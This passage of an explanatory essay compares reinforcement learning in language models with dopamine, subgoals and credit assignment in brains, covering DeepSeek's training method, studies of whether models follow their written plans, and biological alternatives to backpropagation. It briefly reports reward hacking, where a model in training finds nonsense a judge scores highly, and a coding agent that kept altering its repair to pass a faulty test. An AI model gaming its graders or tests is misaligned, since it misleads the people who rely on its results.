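The group's average plays a role similar to the expected reward in the dopamine experiments. If all 16 attempts are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, much as a fully expected reward does not change a dopamine neuron's firing. MENACE had no such expectation, so a win earned three beads however often the machine won.

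Each training step used 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 questions, and the 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million attempts in all. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. The model also began to write much longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often.

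These human-looking habits didn't come from reward alone. The pretrained model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The finished model, R1, went through further stages in which people and other models rewrote examples of its reasoning in a conversational style, so it uses "I" more often than R1-Zero does. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mainly reflects the company's engineering and does not show human-like intelligence in the model.

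The method differs most from the theory of dopamine in having no value function. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek objected that this network is usually about as large as the model itself, and that predicting the reward is very hard because the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. In a test on mathematical problems with a smaller model, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than the group method. It almost caught up when the developers set it to judge each step by the final outcome instead of by value estimates made along the way. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026) still described two widely used methods as working without a learned value function.

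A detour in the corridor shows what a value function can add. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the learner already has accurate values of 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. A side room that leads only back to A would have a value of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Going from A into the side room gives a temporal-difference error of 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.81, or about −0.15, which marks the step as a mistake even if the learner later reaches the reward. DeepSeek's method would give the detour the same positive advantage as every other step in a successful attempt. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that most training of this kind spreads one reward evenly over all the tokens, regardless of their different roles in the reasoning.

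### Would a person learn this way?

In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible", though he thought everything before it was much worse. A model may try several wrong approaches before it finds the right answer, and training then encourages those approaches too. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces only a single number at the end. Turing had made much the same complaint about teaching a machine by reward and punishment alone.

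Karpathy is right about any single attempt, but the problem is smaller over many attempts. If a wrong turn appears as often in failures as in successes, training discourages it about as often as it encourages it, and the effects tend to cancel out. The method is therefore noisy and wasteful, but it does not systematically teach the model to take wrong turns. A developer can make up for the waste by running millions of attempts, which no person could do.

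Karpathy also claimed that people do not learn to solve problems by making hundreds of attempts at one exercise and then reinforcing everything they did in the successful ones. Instead, someone who finds a solution thinks about which parts went well and what to do differently. In his view, people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that people do use reinforcement learning on intellectual tasks. He believes this because assuming it helps him predict what he and others will do. This is weak evidence, since many theories of motivation would make similar predictions. Experiments offer better support for part of his claim. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues found that people given a drug that boosts dopamine learned to choose better-paying options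 more often than people given one that blocks it. But choosing between a few symbols on a screen requires no reasoning, so the result does not show how people learn mathematics.

Animals do not depend entirely on reward either. In the first half of the twentieth century, Edward Tolman and others showed that animals could explore a place without any reward and later use what they had learned there. Dupoux and colleagues compare habits to policies learned from reward without a model of the world, and planning a detour to searching through such a model. A person solving a problem may use both, choosing a method by habit and then reasoning about whether it works. Karpathy's claim is more convincing as a description of how people review their work than as a denial that reward shapes their thinking.

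Developers could bring training closer to human review by scoring each step. That requires a judge, usually another language model, and Karpathy warned that a model in training soon finds nonsense that the judge scores highly. Developers could also give feedback in words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys methods in which a model receives comments from a person, a tool or itself and uses them to improve. Unlike a score of 0, a comment can identify the line where a proof went wrong. Karpathy said in 2025 that language models had no equivalent of human review. By September 2026 there was enough research on verbal feedback to survey, although that does not mean that the leading models learn mainly in this way.

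### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Even if the method is crude, it could still teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training, known as base models. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

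The models trained by reward did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. This can happen if, for example, training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. The average success rate for one attempt then rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

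With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. In one test, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Further analysis suggested that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward-based training made existing abilities more reliable but did not add new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, however, did extend what it could solve.

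*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points to a cause in the formula for the advantage. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are 0 and so are all the advantages, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. If it solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 94% of the time. When two copies of a program play a game against each other, one side usually wins, so there is usually a success to learn from. This may help explain why reinforcement learning found new strategies in Go more readily than it seems to in mathematics.

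Animals face the same limit. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which he based on experiments with cats escaping from puzzle boxes, holds that actions with good results become more likely. On this account, reward can only strengthen something the animal has already done. Greater reliability still matters. A violinist who gets through a passage once in a hundred attempts cannot yet play it in any useful sense, and much of her practice aims to raise that rate. Whether an ability was "already there" also depends on how many attempts one allows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

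Other experiments tried to separate new abilities from old ones by controlling what a model had learned beforehand. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to an accuracy above 69%, then tested them on problems that required two skills together. The gains mostly failed to carry over, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to problems with three to five parts when the model had first seen worked examples of two-part problems. Without those examples, it made no progress, even though it had all the separate skills. The paper cites a contrary 2025 result, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. Cai and colleagues also cite work suggesting that longer and more carefully controlled training can produce new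 abilities.

Much of this evidence comes from fairly small models with published weights, and the largest systems may not have the same limits.

Cai and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles tutoring. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of its ability, then picked ten problems it could barely solve and ten just beyond it. The model trained briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times with five models of seven or eight billion weights. The share of test problems that a model could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of 0.5 points after reinforcement learning alone. The worked solutions helped the models start solving problems they had been failing, and practice made them solve those problems more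 reliably. Similarly, a pupil who is stuck on an exercise may need a hint before more practice helps.

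## Where do a learner's intermediate goals come from?

An intermediate goal, or subgoal, is a state worth reaching because it helps the learner reach a further goal. A hint often works by giving a stuck pupil a nearer goal, such as finding the length of one side of a triangle.

Suppose a task takes ten choices, with four possible actions each time, and only one sequence earns a reward. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, and a learner guessing at random will need about that many attempts on average. If the learner can recognise when its first five choices are right, it will need about 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts to reach this halfway point and, if it can return there at will, another 1,024 to finish, or 2,048 in all. A learner that could recognise every correct choice would need about 40 guesses.

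To save this effort, the learner has to know which states lead to the reward. In machines, this knowledge has come from programmers, learned estimates of value and, more recently, plans that language models write for themselves.

### Goals from programmers and from values

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built a program called the General Problem Solver. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference and looks for an operation that reduces it. If the program could not yet perform that operation, making it possible became the next goal. Similarly, someone who wants to drive to the airport but has no petrol may first head for a petrol station. The program generated its intermediate goals as it worked, but people had told it which operations reduce which differences.

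Reinforcement learning has a similar device called an option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a small policy for one part of a task, such as getting to the door of a room. It specifies where the learner may start using it, which action to take in each state and when to stop. The learner can choose between options as well as single actions.

In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated learners that had to find the shortest path through a grid of four rooms. Some learners started with options, which are ready-made routines for reaching intermediate goals. A learner with options for reaching the doorways learned much faster than one with no options, but a learner whose options led into the corners of the rooms learned much more slowly than the one with none.

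A value function can also steer a learner towards intermediate states without anyone naming them as goals. In the corridor of three rooms described earlier, room B gained value only because it led towards the reward. A learner that picks its moves by value will head for such states. An observer might call them its intermediate goals, but the learner only compares the values of the states within reach and doesn't mark any of them as goals.

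Language models trained by DeepSeek's group method have no separate value function to guide them, but they can write "first find the radius" and continue from that sentence, because everything they write becomes part of their input.

### Does a written plan govern what a model does?

A model could write a sensible plan and then not use it to produce its answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sentences a model writes affect its answer, using 20 solutions to mathematical problems by a model with 14 billion weights. At each sentence, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with that sentence in place and 100 times without it. They then compared the final answers, focusing on cases where the model had replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier point changed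 the final answers more than sentences of calculation did.

When the researchers instead interrupted the model and made it answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. The two findings are compatible, because a plan can determine which calculations follow. One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. A base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so a plan to count four for each of the five digits leads to 20, however carefully the model multiplies. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits.

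Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, studied the internal activity of two small models as they solved puzzles by looking up a chain of two to six facts about made-up words. The researchers replaced the activity for one written step with activity from a version of the puzzle in which that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should have changed to one particular word. This happened 77% of the time in a model with 4 billion weights and 55% in one with 1.7 billion. The smaller model's figure fell to 30% on six-step puzzles. Editing the written step instead changed the larger model's answer 88% of the time, so tests that only edit the text may overstate how closely the written reasoning matches the model's internal process. But these puzzles are artificial, and a step in a chain of facts is much simpler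 than a plan for a long task.

Long tasks usually involve an agent, a language model that takes a series of actions and sees the result of each. Oota, Herrera and colleagues report in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) that agents often depart from their own plans. Depending on the model and the kind of task, between 12% and 68% of runs carried out the declared steps in order. On web tasks, one model kept to 59% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with more than ten. Having more steps to get wrong does not fully explain this drop, since a model with a 90% chance of carrying out each step would complete 59% of five-step plans and 31% of eleven-step plans. The tasks with longer plans may also have been harder.

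When Oota and colleagues used a conventional program to enforce the chosen style of planning, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on programming tasks. The best style for the household tasks was to run several candidate plans and keep the most promising result, so some of the gain on those tasks may have come from having several tries.

The plan itself can also come from people. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to repair faulty software. The standard instructions told the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, repair the code and check the repair. When the researchers removed this plan, the models still followed parts of it, presumably because of their training. One model, Devstral-small, often wrote its test before repairing the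 code even when its instructions put the repair first.

Despite these trained habits, all four models repaired fewer faults without the written plan, and the largest drop was in DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least closely. Repeating the plan every five steps improved every model's results. Plans with a missing step often led to worse results than having no plan, much as the options leading into corners did in Solway's simulation. This was partly because DeepSeek-R1 began to make formatting errors that stopped it from using its tools.

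Departing from a plan is not always a failure. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy problems and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, as an experienced programmer might. Liu and colleagues also found cases where a model wrote a faulty test, kept changing its repair to pass it, and never succeeded. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and repaired the code, though it may have seen the solution in training.

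A plan could lose influence just because it recedes into the past. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B with and without its plan in the conversation. The difference shrank about fourfold between the first action after the plan and the second. Both versions included the model's later notes, which could repeat parts of the plan, so the drop does not show that the model had lost the information in the plan. In another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

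Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when a program deletes older messages to save space. Llama's success rate fell from 57% to 22%, and it was 21% when the program kept the plan but deleted the rest. The researchers lacked the data to calculate margins of error, but the result suggests that the model depended heavily on its record of what it had seen and done. For example, a plan to heat an apple is of little use if the record of where the apple is has been deleted.

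### How people divide a task

People also break tasks into parts, often without instructions. Matthew Botvinick's research group at Princeton, which included Solway, studied whether they choose useful parts.

Solway and colleagues first worked out the best way to divide a task for a learner that must make many different journeys through the same place. They defined the best division as the one that would let the learner discover the best routes in the fewest attempts. The best divisions tended to split a place at its bottlenecks, such as doorways. Many journeys pass through a doorway, so a learner can reuse what it knows about getting there.

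The researchers then taught 40 people the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations, which formed two clusters joined at a bottleneck. Every location had three neighbours, so none stood out by its number of neighbours. Participants never saw a map. The screen highlighted one location at a time, and they had to pick out its neighbours. They then learned that they would make deliveries between random locations, and chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, participants made one of the two bottleneck locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations.

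The bus stop question might have prompted people to look for a central place, so the next two experiments left it out. In one, ten people had to name any location on the shortest route between two others, and they strongly tended to name the bottleneck. In the other, 21 people judged whether a given location lay on the shortest route. Their correct answers were faster when the location was at the bottleneck.

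The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The best division of this puzzle has three parts, one for each position of the largest disk. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one that moved the largest disk once and one that moved it twice. Of 35 participants, 17 chose the one-move solution more often and seven chose the two-move solution more often. People thus seem to plan the moves between parts first and fill in the details later.

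An earlier experiment from the same group connects intermediate goals with the prediction errors studied in dopamine neurons. In 2011 José Ribas-Fernandes, Botvinick and colleagues had people steer a truck on a screen to a package and then to a house. Sometimes the package jumped further from the truck without changing the length of the total journey. Brain recordings showed a response to these jumps, so the brain seems to register setbacks on the way to an intermediate goal separately from setbacks to the whole task.

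These experiments involved small groups and simple tasks. Solway and colleagues suggest that people may find bottlenecks just by learning to predict what comes next, without calculating the best division. In a study they cite, people watched a sequence of pictures that moved between hidden clusters, and they marked those moves as natural breaks. If they are right, useful intermediate goals can arise from the kind of predictive learning that also drives pretraining.

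Other theories give more weight to effort or experience. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes that people balance the quality of a solution against the effort of planning it. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* describes a model that predicts people will group places they often visit on the same journey, even when the map has no bottleneck. Programs can also discover intermediate goals without help. One method counts the shortest paths through each state and picks the states with the most paths as goals. The participants in the town experiment, however, had only seen which locations were neighbours.

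### Who chooses the lessons?

In all these experiments the researchers chose the final goal, whereas children often choose their own. A toddler with a new toy may try it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or stop and imagine what it could do. Dupoux and colleagues use this example to argue that AI systems do not really learn by themselves, because engineers make such choices for them and learning is therefore "outsourced" to human experts.

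They propose a design with three parts, called Systems A, B and M. System A learns by observation, as a language model does in pretraining or as infants do when they get used to the sounds of their native language. System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk. System A's predictions can let System B plan instead of trying everything, and System B's actions can bring System A more useful data, as when a baby turns towards a voice.

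System M switches between the other two. It monitors signals such as uncertainty, prediction error and the body's energy level, and uses them to control what the learner attends to and whether it watches, acts or rehearses something from memory. A child learning to open a box might watch an adult, try it, get stuck and watch again. In AI today, engineers make most of these decisions, such as when to end pretraining and begin reinforcement learning.

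The design is only a sketch, and Dupoux and colleagues think machines that can learn this broadly are probably decades away. They also propose fixing System M's basic rules from the start, as they think evolution did in animals. If that is right, children choose many of their lessons using rules that evolution set.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued that children learn much as scientists do, by testing ideas about causes. A 2007 experiment by Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz gives this view some support. Preschool children saw a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. If an adult had pressed both levers at once, leaving it unclear which lever raised which toy, the children tended to keep playing with that box instead of a new one. If they had seen what each lever did, they preferred the new box. Earlier research found that young children design controlled experiments poorly,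 so they may resemble scientists more in what they choose to investigate than in how carefully they investigate it.

In The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), Gopnik compares three stories about intelligence: a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem is a clay creature that comes to life and, in many versions, escapes control. She told the John Templeton Foundation that this is not a story that "captures what the current systems are doing". In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, but the villagers supply all the ingredients. Gopnik thinks a language model is similar because its abilities depend on what people have written and on the feedback they give it. She therefore calls these models a cultural technology, a way of passing on what other people know.

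The comparison describes where a language model's lessons come from, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't choose its own. People also depend on others for their lessons. Schools set the curriculum, and most pupils wouldn't invent algebra if left to explore.

Some machines already choose some of their intermediate goals. In curiosity-driven learning, the learner rewards itself for finding something it cannot yet predict. If it rewards prediction error alone, however, it can get stuck on something it can never learn to predict. Suppose a robot can look at a blank wall, a television showing random static or a new toy. It predicts the wall perfectly, so its error there is 0. Its error for the static stays at 1 however long it watches, so it would keep watching forever. One solution is to reward the fall in error. If the robot's error for the toy drops from 1 to 0.7, it receives a reward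 of 0.3, but it receives nothing for watching the wall or the static. Infants behave somewhat similarly, paying most attention to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex.

Curiosity has helped programs explore video games, but Dupoux and colleagues note that its use in robots remains limited. They also describe programs that automate part of a teacher's job by generating training tasks at the edge of a learner's ability. Engineers write the rule that makes a program curious, but children don't design their own curiosity either. The claim that AI outsources its learning therefore fairly describes how developers train language models, but networks are not limited to learning this way.

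### Can a network have goals?

Saying that the curious robot wants to understand the toy may only be a convenient way to describe its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such descriptions are legitimate when they reliably predict behaviour. On his view, a chess program has the goal of winning because assuming so lets us predict many of its moves without knowing how it works. Critics reply that by this standard too many things have goals, since we can also predict what a thermostat will do by assuming that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees.

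A stricter test is whether something inside the network represents a future result and shapes the steps towards it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a model's unwritten plans in this way. The representation must cause the model to write a particular later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. In models that met this test, a representation of "accountant" caused the model to write "an" instead of "a" before the noun.

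Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar process when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line about grabbing a carrot, representations of possible rhymes such as "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme. In both cases the model wrote a different line to reach the new ending, which is much of what people mean by having a goal.

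Evidence from other models is weaker. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of models and found information about the coming rhyme in their internal activity at the end of the first line. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on that information to produce the rhyme. The last word of the first line already limits the possible rhymes, so traces of them can be present without guiding what the model writes. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, concludes that implicit planning is universal and appears in models with as few as one billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen's findings fall in between. Models often identified a rhyme in advance, and planning increased with size, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

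A rhyme is also a very short-lived goal. Someone who wants to become a doctor may hold that goal for years, find another way after failing an exam, and give it up if it no longer seems worthwhile. People who deny that networks have goals usually mean goals of this kind. They can point out that a user or developer normally supplies the task, and that agents often drift from their own plans within a dozen steps. Others can reply that people also abandon plans and get many of their goals from parents, employers and biology. When an agent keeps looking for another way to repair a program after several failures, "goal" describes its behavior better than "reflex" does.

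The experiments support the claim that some networks have goals in a limited sense, as internal states that represent a result and help produce it. They do not show that a network cares about the result, or that it would choose the same goal without its training and instructions. A rhyme word may therefore be a model's goal even if the model does not want anything.

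## Does the brain have anything like backpropagation?

A learner improves only by changing the right connections. In a brain or a large network, most connections are many steps away from the behaviour they affect, so it is hard to tell which ones to change and in which direction. Backpropagation solves this problem, called credit assignment, in artificial networks. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the brain could do anything similar.

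### Backpropagation through two weights

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two weights in a row. The first weight, 0.5, multiplies an input of 1 to give a hidden unit an activity of 0.5. The second weight, 2, multiplies that activity to give an output of 1. If the target is 2, the error (output minus target) is −1 and the loss is 0.5.

The second weight follows the same rule as a network with a single weight. Its gradient is the error times the activity coming in, or −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The first weight affects the output only through the second, which doubles any change, so the second weight appears in its gradient:

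gradient for the first weight = error × second weight × input = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises to 0.7 and the second to 2.05. The output becomes 1.435 and the loss falls to about 0.16.

Backpropagation gets the −2 by sending the output's error back through the second weight, which gives the hidden unit its own error. If a hidden unit feeds several others, its error is the sum of what comes back from each. If a unit transforms its total input before passing it on, its error is also multiplied by the slope of that transformation. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives every gradient in one backward pass. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would instead take a million extra runs for a million weights.

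The first synapse is the problem for a brain, because it can't even change in the right direction without information about the strength of another synapse, on a different cell. If the second weight were −2, the output would be −1, the error −3 and the first weight's gradient −3 × −2 × 1 = +6, so the first weight should go down instead of up.

A signal that reaches many neurons alike, as dopamine largely does, doesn't contain this information. Neurons could still learn from such a signal by trial and error. But *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) explains that learning this way becomes much slower in larger networks, because each neuron's contribution is harder to detect when many others are varying too.

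### Objections from biology

Stephen Grossberg named the best-known objection the weight transport problem. Neurons send signals one way along their output fibres, called axons, so errors would have to come back along other connections. Each return connection would need the same weight as the matching forward connection, which is 2 in the example, and would have to change whenever that weight changed. The brain has many two-way connections, but neuroscientists don't believe they match this precisely. Francis Crick pointed out that backpropagation, taken literally, seems to need rapid signals running backwards along axons. Axons carry some information backwards, but orders of magnitude too slowly.

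Another objection concerns timing. An artificial network computes its output, stores every unit's activity, and only then sends the errors back. In the brain, signals travel in both directions all the time, so an error signal from a higher brain area could get mixed up with signals about what the animal is seeing.

Errors can also be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. A neuron that normally fires five times a second could signal −3 by slowing to two, but it cannot signal −8. Synapses have a similar limit. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) note in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* that a neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, which is known as Dale's law. Gradient descent can change a weight from positive to negative, but a real synapse cannot switch from exciting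 to inhibiting.

### Return connections that don't match

Lillicrap and colleagues tested whether the return weights need to match at all. They replaced them with fixed random numbers, a method they called feedback alignment. In the two-weight network, a return weight of 1 instead of 2 would halve the correction to the first weight but leave its direction right. It is more surprising that the network can learn even when the return weight has the wrong sign. With a return weight of −1 and a step size of 0.1, it develops like this:

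| Steps of training | First weight | Second weight | Output (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 2.16 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −1.14 | 1.67 | −1.91 |
| 12 | −2.44 | −0.44 | 1.08 |
| 15 | −2.58 | −0.77 | 1.98 |

At first the output gets worse, because the first weight moves the wrong way. Once that weight is negative, so is the hidden unit's activity, and the ordinary rule starts to lower the second weight. When the second weight becomes negative too, it has the same sign as the return connection. The forward weights have then adapted to the feedback, and from that point the corrections to both weights improve the output.

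On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, networks trained with feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of images, averaged over 20 runs, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. The error rate for feedback alignment was still only 2.4% after the researchers removed half of the forward and return connections at random. A useful correction need only point, on average, within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would give, although learning is slow near that limit.

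These results show that exact symmetry is unnecessary, at least in small networks. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that the method works well in shallow networks but gets worse with depth. The second weight in the table also changed sign, so solving the transport problem this way can break Dale's law.

Return connections might instead learn to match the forward ones. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this could happen. Suppose a forward weight starts at 2 and a return weight at −1. If learning always changes both by the same amount, and each also loses 10% of its strength at every step, the difference between them shrinks from 3 to 2.7, then to 2.43, and is below 0.3 after 22 steps. Neither synapse needs information about the other's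 strength, but something has to ensure that both change by the same amount.

### Changing activity before weights

Song and colleagues think the search for backpropagation in the brain may be a mistake. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the network's activity changes as a result. They propose the reverse order, which they call prospective configuration. The activity first settles into a pattern that fits the right answer, and the weights then change to make the network more likely to produce that pattern by itself.

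This order arises naturally in predictive coding networks, which are long-established models of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons measure the difference between the predicted and actual activity. When the network receives the right answer, the activities shift until the sum of the squared differences is as small as possible.

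In the two-weight network, the output is now held at the target of 2 and only the hidden activity, h, can move. The quantity to minimise, called the energy, is:

energy = ½ (h − 0.5)² + ½ (2 − 2h)²

It is smallest at h = 0.9. The hidden unit has moved from 0.5 to 0.9 before any weight has changed, leaving a gap of 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of two quantities available at the synapse, the gap at the unit it feeds into and the activity of the unit it comes from. This gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first weight and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the second.

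The method is still closely related to backpropagation. The hidden gap of 0.4 is the output gap of 0.2 times the second weight of 2, as it would be in backpropagation. Predictive coding, in its usual form, therefore also needs matching return weights. Unlike in backpropagation, the activities have already moved by the time the errors reach their final values. Earlier researchers treated this movement as a nuisance and tried to suppress it, but Song and colleagues argue that it improves learning.

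They illustrate the benefit with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose the sight of the river excites a hidden unit that in turn predicts both the sound and the smell, and that all three weights are 1. Both expectations then start at 1, and only the sound should change. After one correction with a step size of 0.2, the bear's expectations on its next visit are:

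| | Sound of water | Smell of salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation weakens the shared connection from sight to the hidden unit, which also lowers the correct expectation of smelling salmon. In prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at two-thirds. That is too low to predict the smell fully, so the weight to smell rises to compensate. The expected sound is corrected less in this one step, but for every 1 by which it falls, the expected smell falls by only about 0.17, compared with 0.56 under backpropagation.

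The researchers simulated networks that had to update their weights after every example, as an animal must. With the best step size for each method, prospective configuration learned to classify images faster than backpropagation, which relied more on averaging its corrections over many examples. But these networks were tiny compared with a language model, and letting the activity settle before each update takes a lot of computation on ordinary hardware.

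The researchers also compared the two methods with human behaviour. In one experiment, people moved a stick to a target while a disturbance pushed it one way against a blue background and the other way against a red one. Some later trials paired the red background with the disturbance previously used with blue. These trials changed how people then moved against a blue background. A small predictive coding network showed the same effect, because the familiar disturbance reactivated a hidden unit that represented the blue context. A network trained by backpropagation did not, because that unit was inactive when the background was red, and a weight leading out of an inactive unit has a gradient of zero.

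More abstract models had already explained this result by assuming that people infer which context they are in. The network shows how neurons might make that inference, but the experiment measured only movements, which other mechanisms could also produce.

### Where could the errors be?

Any of these schemes must represent the errors somewhere in the brain. One candidate is the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. The cortex's pyramidal neurons have some dendrites near the cell body and a long one, the apical dendrite, that reaches towards the surface of the cortex. Signals from the senses tend to arrive near the cell body, and signals from higher areas at the far end of the apical dendrite. A neuron might therefore separate the two kinds of signal by location, rather than by handling them at different times as an artificial network does.

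Galloni and colleagues built a model on this idea. Inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the excitation that normally reaches the apical dendrite from above. If the excitation is 5 and the inhibition is 5, the dendrite stays at 0. If the right answer then raises the excitation to 6, the active synapses near the cell body strengthen, and if it lowers the excitation to 4, they weaken. A dendrite can therefore register errors of either sign without any neuron firing at a negative rate. The same signal pushes the neuron's activity up or down, which passes the correction to the layer below. The model, which kept excitatory and inhibitory cells separate in keeping with Dale's law, learned to classify images. It did poorly when the connections onto the cancelling neurons stayed at their random starting values, so those connections apparently have to be learned too.

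The other candidate is a separate set of neurons. Some cells in the cortex respond when an animal senses something other than what it expected, and researchers have found such responses in areas for vision, hearing and movement. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the cortex already has neurons that signal errors, it probably uses them to learn.

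Their circuit gives each area of the cortex two populations of pyramidal cells. Representation neurons, which they place in a deep layer (layer 5), pass information about the world from area to area. Error neurons, nearer the surface, pass errors in the opposite direction. Each error neuron multiplies the error it receives by the slope of a nearby representation neuron's response, a factor that backpropagation also uses. If the representation neuron is firing at its limit, the slope is zero and the error neuron doesn't fire.

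The representation neuron receives its ordinary input in one compartment and the error in another, and adds them in its cell body. Its synapses change according to the error, which is the difference between the cell body's voltage and the voltage that the ordinary input alone would have produced. Signals flow in both directions and synapses change continuously, so learning has no separate phases.

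Max and colleagues compared this circuit with two earlier models that compute errors in dendrites. Each was trained to imitate an artificial network of the same shape. The new circuit did as well as ordinary backpropagation, while the earlier models learned poorly when errors had to cross more than two areas. A dendritic model must compute a new difference in every area, so small mismatches between excitation and inhibition can distort the signal. The comparison did not include the model by Galloni and colleagues, and no layer had more than 32 representation units. Even backpropagation did not fully succeed on the largest task.

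The circuit answers the objection about timing better than it answers the other objections. At each step, the simulation copied the forward weights onto the return connections, with some noise, as a quick substitute for learning them. It also allowed error neurons to have negative outputs and synapses to switch between excitation and inhibition. Max and colleagues list both as unsolved problems and suggest possible remedies.

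Researchers can also test this circuit in animals. In the simulations, large variations among representation neurons did not prevent learning, but small variations among error neurons did, because they could reverse an error's sign. If the brain uses this circuit, disturbing the upper-layer error neurons should harm an animal's learning more than disturbing the layer 5 representation neurons by the same amount.

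Some of the simulated networks learned well even though their weight changes pointed up to 90 degrees away from those that backpropagation would have made. Evidence that a brain learns efficiently across many areas would therefore not show that it uses backpropagation. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look for the teaching signals themselves.

### Looking for teaching signals in mice

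In an ordinary task, nobody knows which neurons should become more active. Valerio Francioni, who did the work described here with Mark Harnett's group at MIT, gives the example of someone learning the piano. Recordings might show which brain activity changes with practice, but not which neurons to adjust to make the person play better. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a signal is changing a neuron's activity in the right direction.

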